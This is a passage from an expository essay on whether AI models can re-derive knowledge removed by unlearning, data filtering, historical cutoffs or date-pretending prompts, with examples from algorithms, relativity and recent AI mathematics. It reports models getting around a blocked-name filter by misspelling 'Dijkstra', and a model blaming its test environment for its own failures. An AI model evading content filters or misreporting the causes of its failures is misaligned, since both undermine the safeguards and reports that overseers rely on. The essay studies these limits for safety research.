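"Never recovered" is also weaker than it sounds. A model that succeeds once in 100 trials has a better than one in four chance of failing 128 times in a row:

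0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28.

Zhao and colleagues found that the number of algorithms recovered usually stopped rising within two to five rounds. They suggest that running more trials would recover more algorithms than running longer ones. Someone with a good automatic test could run thousands of trials.

### Dijkstra's algorithm, forgotten and recovered

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one place to every other place on a map. Edsger Dijkstra devised it in 1956, by his own account in about twenty minutes. Suppose roads connect four towns: A–B is 10 km, A–C is 3, B–C is 4, B–D is 2 and C–D is 8. The algorithm records the shortest distance it has found so far from A to each town. At each step it settles the nearest unsettled town, meaning it treats that town's distance as final, and checks whether going through it shortens the route to any neighbour.

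| Town settled | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Distance to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 3 | unknown |
| C | 0 | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The direct road to B is 10 km long, but going through C takes only 3 + 4 = 7 km. Settling the nearest unsettled town is safe because any other route to it would first have to reach another unsettled town, which is at least as far away, and no road has a negative length.

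The Bellman–Ford algorithm also finds these distances, but on a map of 1,000 towns it may have to check every road 999 times. If a road runs in each direction between every pair of towns, that is about a billion checks, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm needs at most a couple of million steps. The task's time limit ruled out Bellman–Ford, which the model had retained.

Zhao and colleagues print a successful run by the Qwen model with a chain of thought and no hint. In round 1, the model considered Bellman–Ford and another slow method, wrote that it was stuck, and tried out a program that gave wrong answers. In round 2, it submitted a program that treated every road as having the same length, and the verifier pointed out the mistake. In round 3, it went back to Bellman–Ford, which ran out of time, and the verifier explained why that method is slow on maps with many roads.

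In round 4 the model worked backwards from the time limit and found that it could meet the limit without a heap by scanning all the unprocessed towns after each step for the one with the smallest distance. The resulting program, an implementation of Dijkstra's algorithm, passed in under a second.

A heap stores items so that the smallest is always quick to find, and textbook versions of Dijkstra's algorithm often use one. Because the model mentioned doing without a heap, I suspect it had retained part of the textbook version.

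It also had help from algorithms the researchers had left in place. Bellman–Ford updates distances in the same way as Dijkstra's algorithm, and Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest network connecting all the towns, keeps adding whichever town is closest to the network. Combining Prim's way of choosing a town with Bellman–Ford's way of updating distances very nearly gives Dijkstra's algorithm.

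In a failed run, the same model came close to the solution in round 10, when it considered processing towns in order of their current distance. It dismissed this as belonging to Prim's algorithm and went back to Bellman–Ford. By round 20 it was suggesting that the time limit might be a mistake.

Feedback made this model succeed more often but added little to the range of algorithms it recovered. In the April version, its average recovery rate without hints was 9.5% with no verifier, 21.8% when it checked its own work and 34.8% when DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, checked it. It recovered the same five algorithms with no verifier as with its own feedback, and DeepSeek's feedback added only Prim's, in 1.6% of trials. Without a verifier, its answers also grew shorter from round to round and it sometimes blamed the testing environment for its failures, which Zhao and colleagues call "thought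 collapse".

### How much the hints gave away

The researchers offered two levels of hint. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the general hint was to pick the unvisited place that seems closest to the start and use it to update its neighbours, which is already the main idea. The step-by-step hint was the whole algorithm in plain English. These are the recovery rates of the Qwen model with a chain of thought on five of the ten algorithms in the April version:

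| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's | Finds the largest number that divides two others | 65% | 98% | 100% |
| Dijkstra's | Finds the shortest routes from one place | 23% | 84% | 98% |
| Prim's | Finds the cheapest network connecting all places | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finds a phrase in a text | 0% | 10% | 18% |
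| Strassen's | Multiplies two square grids of numbers (matrices) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Strassen's algorithm multiplies two matrices cut into quarters using seven smaller multiplications, where the obvious method takes eight. Even with the April hint, which listed all seven, no model wrote a program that passed. The Qwen model solved five of the eight versions of the problem only after further reinforcement learning on the problem itself.

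The revised hint adds practical advice, such as switching to ordinary multiplication once the matrices are 32 by 32 or smaller. With the revised step-by-step hints, two of the three models recovered all 20 algorithms. Difficulty writing fast code probably contributed a lot to the failures in April, since the model had nothing left to invent.

For the same reason, success with step-by-step hints isn't evidence that a model can recover filtered knowledge. Anyone who could write such hints for a missing procedure would already know the procedure. The general hints are closer to what a user who partly knows the procedure might supply, and they made a big difference for Dijkstra's algorithm and none for Prim's. Even the trials without hints gave the model some information, because the task stated that a method existed and how fast it had to be.

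Hints helped much less when models still remembered the algorithms. The intact Qwen model averaged 81% without hints and 79% with step-by-step ones. On the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, its success rate fell from 45% to 2%. Zhao and colleagues think the model recalls the algorithm when it has no hint, but tries to follow the hint when given one and misreads it. With hints, the unlearned model's average in April rose from 22% to 81%. This is some evidence that it wasn't just recalling the algorithms, although it also had far more room to improve.

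### Blocking only the name

In another test, Zhao and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and kept the models from writing the names of algorithms by setting the probability of certain tokens to zero at each step. The models got around short lists of blocked tokens. When "Dijkstra" was blocked, Qwen wrote "Dijsktra", and when that was blocked too, it wrote "DJikstra". The final list for this algorithm had 42 tokens, including the single letters "D" and "d" in some positions.

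The researchers added two larger models to this test, with 32 trials per algorithm instead of 128.

| Model | Mean recovery before | Mean recovery after | Algorithms recovered before | Algorithms recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, with chain of thought | 80.7% | 57.9% | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
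| Gemma 4 31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four models, mean recovery fell by 23.2 percentage points. Coverage, the share of algorithms that a model recovered at least once, fell from 98.8% to 92.5%, and the two smaller models accounted for all of that drop.

Some of the harm was unrelated to names, because the blocked tokens also occur in ordinary reasoning. Scores fell by an average of 3.7 points on a coding test and 6.0 points on a mathematics test. But that hardly explains why the smaller Qwen model went from 70% to zero on the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which splits a network in two by cutting the connections with the smallest total weight. In one trial, the model only looked for the single point whose connections had the smallest total weight. The algorithm was still in its weights, so the model seems to have needed the name to retrieve it. A model that fails after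 unlearning may likewise have lost the ability to retrieve an algorithm while keeping most of the knowledge.

### Whether the results are an upper bound

Zhao and colleagues treat recovery after unlearning as an upper bound on what a model could do if the knowledge were really gone. They reason that leftover knowledge can only help, so a model with none would do no better. The first half of that argument is sound, and leftover knowledge is a real concern here. Dijkstra's algorithm was among the least thoroughly forgotten of the twenty, which makes its recovery less impressive.

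In April, the researchers tried to rule out leftover knowledge of the algorithms by training a lightly scrambled copy of the unlearned Qwen model to imitate the original. Earlier work suggests that knowledge a model no longer shows tends not to survive such copying. The copy could recover the same algorithms, which is some evidence that recovery doesn't depend on leftover knowledge, though light scrambling may leave much of that knowledge in place.

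However, unlearning also lowered Gemma's average score on a competition mathematics test from 82.2 to 68.0. It presumably made the model worse at inventing algorithms too, a handicap that a model that had never read about Dijkstra's algorithm would not have.

The reward may have specifically hurt the model's attempts to reinvent the algorithm. In the revised version, the judge withheld the reward whenever the model correctly described how the algorithm works, even if it presented the description as a new derivation. Unlike filtering, this training discouraged the model from working out the algorithm, which it had to do in the next stage. That might be why the model dropped the right idea in round 10 of the failed run.

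Results on Dijkstra's algorithm also suggest that the scores measure more than knowledge. Without hints, Gemma recovered the algorithm more often after unlearning than before, when it scored 52%. The task told models not to adapt existing algorithms, so an intact model may recognise the right answer as an existing one and look for something else. With its memory intact, the Qwen model without a chain of thought scored 2% on this task, but 90% after a general hint pointed it to the answer.

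The published rates could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of what a filtered model would do, and the claim of an upper bound doesn't hold. Repeating the unlearning would help a little, since the researchers did it only once for each model and algorithm and can't tell how much the results vary. Training from scratch would help much more. O'Brien and colleagues have already pretrained larger filtered models, so a well-funded group could train a 4-billion-parameter model that has never seen these twenty algorithms, although the model would also need training in reasoning.

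Nobody appears to have repeated the unlearning experiment on a larger model. The largest model in either version, used in April, had 14 billion parameters and was much smaller than the systems that proved open conjectures later in the year. Unlearning is possible in somewhat larger models. Wang and colleagues unlearned facts in models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but they didn't ask those models to work the facts out again. Only the developers of the leading closed models have the weights needed to run unlearning on them.

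## 2026: models trained only on old texts, and the relativity test

Unlearning always leaves some doubt about what is still in a model's weights. Historical language models largely avoid this doubt, because a model trained only on texts from before a discovery never learned about it. In effect, the forget domain is everything after the cutoff date.

### Hassabis's test and its critics

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested the best-known use for such a model, which is to train it on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the debate, dates the proposal to early 2026 and describes it as a test of real creativity and understanding of the physical world.

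In a more formal version, the Einstein Test, a committee of experts chooses the discovery after the developers submit their system, so nobody can prepare a model for relativity in particular. The committee also assembles the training texts and describes the problems that scientists of the time faced. The model can then request experiments. The experts supply the result of any experiment that was feasible at the time, and they carry out any new one the model designs. To pass, the model has to produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

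The experiments make this quite a different test, because a model that can order measurements can also obtain contingent knowledge.

Elon Musk objected, according to NewsNowGR, that Einstein was an extreme exception among humans, so a system that matched him would be a superintelligence, not just an AGI. He has a point, since almost no physicist alive in 1911 would have passed the test. The mathematician David Hilbert came closest, but he had first heard Einstein lecture on the problem. A model that fails may therefore still reason as well as nearly every scientist, and ordinary good scientists found most of what a filter would remove.

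Another difficulty is deciding what to tell the model. Suppose the prompt asks for a theory of gravity that explains Mercury's orbit. That hints that the answer is a new theory rather than an unseen planet, and it also reveals which puzzle matters. Astronomers in 1911 couldn't fully explain the moon's motion either, but that was because they kept time by the Earth's rotation, which isn't quite steady, and not because of a flaw in the law of gravity. Without any guidance, though, the model has no reason to work on gravity.

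### What was still missing in 1911

The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Zahavy regards the equivalence principle as the jump that language models can't make, but Einstein published it in 1907, so a model trained on everything printed up to 1911 would have it in its training data.

In June 1911 Einstein used the principle to predict that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by an angle of

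2*GM* / (*c*²*R*) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ radians,

or 0.88 seconds of arc, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the sun's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. (His own arithmetic gave 0.83.) The finished theory of 1915 gives exactly twice as much,

4*GM* / (*c*²*R*) ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ radians,

or 1.75 seconds of arc, because space near the sun is curved as well. What the model would have to find, then, is that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and which equations govern it. Most of the mathematics was already in print, some of it since the 1860s.

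The factor of two in the bending of starlight would be a good way to grade the model's answer. Astronomy books already gave the missing 43 seconds of arc in Mercury's orbit, so a model could adjust a theory until it produced them. But nobody measured the bending of starlight until 1919, so a model trained on a clean 1911 corpus couldn't fit its theory to that number.

Language is a practical obstacle. The larger historical models learned mostly from English, but Einstein wrote these papers in German, and the main works on curved spaces were in German, French or Italian.

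### Three historical models

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis produced GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on texts from before 1900. The label on one release suggests a corpus of about 22 billion tokens. With that cutoff, the model would have to discover special relativity (1905) and the equivalence principle just to reach the starting point of Hassabis's test.

TypewriterLM has the most suitable cutoff date for the relativity test. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe training the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library, and 0.13% comes from Royal Society papers.

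Talkie is the largest of the three, with 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Its developers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The corpus includes newspapers, and newspapers reported in November 1919 that an eclipse had confirmed Einstein's prediction, so talkie can't be used for the relativity test.

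Both teams mention Hassabis's idea as a reason to build such models, but neither reports a relativity test on its own models. They do report the models' general capabilities. Luo and colleagues gave all three models, and two modern ones, two sets of multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score about 25%. One set is the harder questions from a school science test. In the other, the model has to choose how a description of an everyday situation continues.

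| Model | Training texts | Parameters | School science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern web text | 1.55 billion | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern text | 4 billion | 51.6% | 65.9% |

GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on school science. A system at that level isn't going to derive relativity, whether or not other language models could.

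Modern phrasing accounts for some of the gap. When Luo and colleagues had a subset of the everyday questions rewritten in 19th-century prose, Qwen3-4B fell to 54.0% and Talkie scored 52.3%. But choosing a sensible next sentence takes far less reasoning than a derivation.

### Learning to program from a 1930 education

The experiment most relevant to filtering concerned computer programming, a field that didn't exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues took models trained on pre-1931 text, showed them a few short Python programs, and asked them to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. They ran the same test on modern models with the same design but trained on web pages, which include a lot of code.

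The historical models did far worse. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best reported case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *f* and *x* wraps round to *c*. The task was to write the decoder, and Talkie copied the function but changed the plus sign to a minus. This correct one-character change suggests that the model had some grasp of what undoing an operation means.

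Success rates rose slowly but steadily with the computation used in training. This is some evidence that a model can learn a little of a missing field from examples in the prompt, and that bigger models learn more. It still falls far short of working out the field with no examples.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie rated a second world war unlikely, though it listed tension between China and Japan as a possible cause. No amount of reasoning could have settled that question in 1930. Talkie also predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026. Liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five days in 1929, so this mistake comes from the model's weakness and not from the cutoff.

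### How later knowledge gets in

A cutoff date alone does not keep later information out of a corpus. The Decoder gives the example of a book from 1925 reprinted in 1960 with a new preface. Library catalogues also contain wrong dates, and editors add footnotes to old texts. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but Talkie still had some information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. They also found that modern AI models, the most accurate programs for reading scanned pages, tended to insert modern facts into the text.

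Luo and colleagues traced one kind of leak to Harvard's catalogue, which sometimes dates a periodical by the year it began. Later volumes of any series that started before 1913 could therefore pass the filter. A series on American mineral resources that started in 1882 is probably where TypewriterLM learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in a congressional journal that began in 1789.

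This kind of leak would be a particular problem for the relativity test, because physicists publish in long-running journals. The *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* began in 1827, and in 1916 it published the astronomer Willem de Sitter's English account of Einstein's new theory.

Old Chinese books are even harder to sort by date, because the open collections often give no dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on texts written before 1840. He first dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When he gave the model trained on this corpus an old term for a train, "fire-wheel carriage", it continued with "what is now called a train". After he re-dated and cleaned the corpus, a new model continued with a guess based on the words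 themselves, "so named because it has the force of fire".

The cleaned corpus still contained some later text. Liu searched it for signs that his filters had not checked for, and found at least four whole books that seem to date from after 1840 and a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Fine-tuning can also introduce modern knowledge, because the examples that teach a model to answer questions normally come from a modern model. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate Talkie's answers during reinforcement learning. After this training, a smaller version of Talkie wrote in listicles. In a relativity test, a more serious risk is that such a judge might give slightly higher marks to physics that sounds right to a modern reader, and so steer the model towards the answer without stating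 it.

Luo and colleagues were stricter. Every word in their fine-tuning answers had to come from an old source passage, except for a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) write in *Time Machine Experiments* that the boundary has to hold in the system as people use it, not only in the base model.

### How researchers measure leakage

One method measures a model's loss, or surprise, on descriptions of later events. A word to which the model gave probability *p* adds log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a word given an even chance adds 1 bit and a word given one chance in 1,024 adds 10. Levine and colleagues did this for nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's loss rose for events after 1930, most of all for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

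Some texts are harder to predict whatever the reader knows, so Liu divided his model's surprise by that of a modern model on the same passages. For a Chinese history written after the cutoff, the result was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840. The increase is

1.326 / 0.958 ≈ 1.38,

or 38%. Modern models compared with one another in the same way showed a change of about 1% at most.

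However, the curve rose gradually, starting before 1840. Most of the later material in his corpus is court records, which end in 1820. Liu then trained smaller models with and without a set of later court records, and their curves separated in the 1820s, where the extra records begin. So the method shows how well the corpus covers each period, but it can't rule out a few stray documents. None of his tests on the model revealed the late books he had found by searching the corpus.

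Asking the model directly is a more specific test. Luo and colleagues asked historical models about 1,744 events since 1700, and a modern model graded the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the correct year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The looser standard required only the detail.

| Model (version tuned for questions) | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, loose | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, loose |
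|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Talkie's 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. These rates are low, but a model that can hardly recall the French Revolution may also fail to recall a leaked page about the Korean War. The two larger models leaked most, perhaps only because they recall more. As historical models improve, the same stray pages will probably start to matter.

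If a model answered the relativity test correctly, the examiners would still have to search its training corpus for later physics, including the figure of 1.75 seconds of arc, and check that the model could justify each step of its derivation.

### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a leading model to answer as if it were 1911 would be much cheaper. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on three large models. When asked directly about something that had changed since the pretended date, such as who was president, the models gave the older answer about 82.5% of the time.

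They did much worse when the later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, the researchers set the date to 2018 and asked in which year the Tokyo Olympics would be held. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the Games to 2021. On questions like this, the instruction changed the answer only about 19.2% of the time. Models trained to reason at length did better, with DeepSeek-R1 at about 70% and OpenAI's o3 at about 50%.

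Better instructions help models ignore facts from after a pretended date, but only partly. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the pretended date and then list relevant facts with their years. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 51% to 66%. Telling it to think step by step lowered the share to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the later facts it was supposed to ignore. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions and similarly found that structured reasoning narrowed the gap between pretended and real ignorance but didn't close it.

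A relativity test run this way would consist almost entirely of indirect questions. A modern model asked how far starlight bends near the sun could leave out Einstein's name and still be biased toward 1.75 arcseconds. Even if it produced a derivation, nobody could tell whether it had reasoned its way to that figure or worked backwards from a figure in its training data.

### A limit of language models, or of small ones

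If today's historical models failed the relativity test, the obvious explanation would be that they are small and have read little. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, training Talkie took about

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their 2026 models, but Meta did for Llama 3.1, one of the models that Gao and colleagues tested. It has 405 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so

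6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

about 1,800 times as much as Talkie. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than Llama 3.1, and they have also had long reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Talkie has not.

Even the small models in the unlearning experiments were trained on far more data than Talkie. The Qwen model that reinvented Dijkstra's algorithm has only 4 billion parameters, but its developer, Alibaba, trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 140 times the size of Talkie's corpus.

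Old text is also of poor quality. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on pre-1931 texts read by conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%.

Historical models will get better, but there may not be enough old text for them to match frontier models. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. Developers could make up some of the difference with reinforcement learning on old problems that have checkable answers, such as those in nineteenth-century Cambridge mathematics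 exams. Checking a calculation needn't reveal any later physics to the model.

There are two ways to find out whether a model failed because it was too small. One is to test a series of increasingly large models. If none gets closer to the answer, that is some evidence of a limit in the method, whereas slow improvement, as in the Python test, suggests a limit of small models. The other is to use a control. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained it on web pages. If such a twin can't complete a derivation even when given the physical premises, a historical model's failure at the same derivation is not evidence that it lacks originality. So far they have compared the two only on standard tests and on Python. Talkie did worse on average, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap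 in knowledge.

A filtered frontier model would be much better able to work out the missing knowledge than any of these historical models, since it could draw on later science, as Feynman did. A historical model's failure would therefore be only weak evidence that a filter on virology would hold, while a success would be strong evidence that the filter could fail, provided that the examiners could rule out leakage.

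Smaller discoveries than relativity would probably be more useful for judging filters, and Levine and colleagues suggest several that came soon after Talkie's cutoff. One is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on what machines can compute. Its main result can be derived by reasoning, and the problem it solves was in print by 1928. Another is Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process behind the photocopier. By 1930 physicists had long known that light makes some materials conduct electricity and that static charge attracts powder. A model could combine those facts into a proposal for a copying machine, but Carlson had to experiment to find which material and powder would work.

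## Autumn 2026: new mathematics, and failures at open-ended research

The leading models of 2026 reason far better than any model that researchers have trained on old texts or made to forget an algorithm. Open problems can test them because an answer that nobody knows is missing from every training corpus, just as if a perfect filter had removed it. A model that answers correctly must have worked the answer out.

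The experimenter does have to check that no one has already solved the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten problems from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts. In May 2026 another OpenAI model did refute a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom was among the mathematicians who verified the refutation.

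According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche*, a November study in *PNAS* found that GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced this refutation by itself in eight attempts. If the model's training data ended before May, this was re-derivation in the strict sense, because the result already existed but wasn't in that data.

### Hundreds of results at once

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten long-open problems. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation in total. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solve or make progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. Nearly every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier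 AI model*. A result took on average roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

That is about one problem in eleven. The model could probably solve more with repeated attempts, though the rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, whose checker would reject a sign error.

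### How fast anyone can multiply matrices

Strassen's algorithm, which Zhao and colleagues asked small models to reinvent, needs seven multiplications of quarter-size matrices instead of eight. One can apply the same trick to each of the seven, and again to the pieces of those. Doubling the number of rows then multiplies the work by 7, so for *n* rows the work grows as

*n*^(log₂ 7) ≈ *n*^2.81.

Mathematicians call 2.81 the exponent of the method. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries and a program has to produce each of them. For decades people found methods with lower exponents, and the usual conjecture was that the exponent could get as close to 2 as one liked.

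| Method or limit | Exponent | Doubling the rows multiplies the work by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 8 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 |
| Best method known in 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI's method, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 |
| Conjectured limit | 2 | 4 |

On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent for matrix multiplication can't go below 2.25, or 9/4. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that minimum is half a billion, while the ordinary method uses a trillion.

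A new method only has to work, but a limit has to hold for every method anyone could ever devise. The proof gets there through a problem that seems to have nothing to do with matrices:

1. Take several separate lists and ask whether any of them contains a repeated item. A network of simple operations can find out by sorting each list and comparing neighbours.
2. Suppose somebody could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. The algebra behind that method would make it possible to compress many of these networks into one.
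3. The compressed network would be smaller than any network that can do the job.
4. So no such method of multiplying matrices exists.

Before November nobody had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication was higher than 2. Kasanmascheff writes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the figure of 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any limit above 2. The model may also have proved something important that OpenAI hadn't mentioned. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one intermediate step implies a new lower bound on the size of circuits that look for repeated items, a kind of result researchers had sought since the early 1970s.

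### Two more famous problems

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of *n* yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The best methods people had found take about 1.3ⁿ, so ten more choices still multiply the work by about 14. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method must take at least *c*ⁿ steps, for some fixed *c* above 1.

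On October 26 OpenAI and Anthropic both released refutations by their models. In the new algorithms, the base keeps falling towards 1 as the number of choices grows. OpenAI's version also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that both companies date the discovery to October 16.

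Wolf had argued that training a model to give the expected answer doesn't teach it to reject the textbook consensus. Hundreds of papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and most experts expected the matrix multiplication exponent to be 2. In both cases, the models proved the opposite of the prevailing view in their training data.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. If none of these real parts exceeds *s*, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to *x* is off by at most about *x*^*s*, ignoring slowly growing factors. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved that none exceeds 7/8. For *x* = 10²⁴, this limits the error to about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

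Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search towards certain approaches while the model developed the arguments. He says Claude was far ahead of him by the end and that he doesn't yet understand every part of the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean. On November 21, Lean specialists confirmed that the files compile and that the statement they prove is the Riemann hypothesis. Because Alpöge guided the search, this proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do unaided than the October release is.

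### What the models had already read

These proofs show that a model can reach conclusions that no text contains, but not that it could do so without the surrounding literature. The model that found the 9/4 limit was presumably trained on much of the published work on matrix multiplication since Strassen, and on sorting networks and circuits. A thorough filter would have removed much of that work along with the result.

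Existing literature seems to have contributed to these results. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says the October proof uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had never put together. At first glance, he found the November proof much less familiar. Two companies' models refuted the same hypothesis on the same day, which may also mean that the necessary ideas were already in print, although the companies may have just tried the same famous problem once their models were strong enough.

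Outsiders can't easily tell how much the model borrowed for each proof. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of its October results. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo says he would have preferred a human to refute his hypothesis, because a human could have explained the thinking behind the refutation.

In another way, open problems are harder than filtered ones. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but somebody has already discovered everything that a filter removes, often with ordinary methods. Small models have reinvented some well-known algorithms after unlearning them, when they still knew related ones.

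A narrow filter, which removes a theorem but leaves the rest of its field, therefore looks very weak against the models of late 2026. The proofs are much poorer evidence about a filter that removes the whole field. A developer could get better evidence by taking an open problem that its model has solved, training an equally strong model without the literature on that subject, and testing whether the new model can solve the problem too.

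### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations used to encrypt and sign much of the internet's traffic. One coefficient of each curve comes from a seed, a 160-bit number that a public formula scrambles. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it of choosing them to create a backdoor.

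Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, recalled making the seeds by scrambling a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Nobody ever found the phrase. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for it in 2023.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model where the seeds came from, without giving it any hints. It found out in less than half an hour, in steps that Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) sets out:

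1. The model ignored the joke and guessed that the seeds came from a random number generator of a kind common in the 1990s.
2. It wrote a program to compare 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This is typical of lrand48, a generator in the standard library of the C programming language, and had one chance in 5,810 of happening by accident.
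3. The seeds of the best-known curves keep only part of each number the generator produced. The model used a standard mathematical technique called lattice reduction to reconstruct the generator's internal state from those parts.
4. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which turned out to be the time on the computer's clock.

The model recovered ten starting times, all between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. Valsorda rewrote the procedure himself and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

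These matches can't be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and the model never had to go beyond the 7,026th candidate of a run to reach one of these curves. That makes about

63,000,000 × 7,026 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹¹

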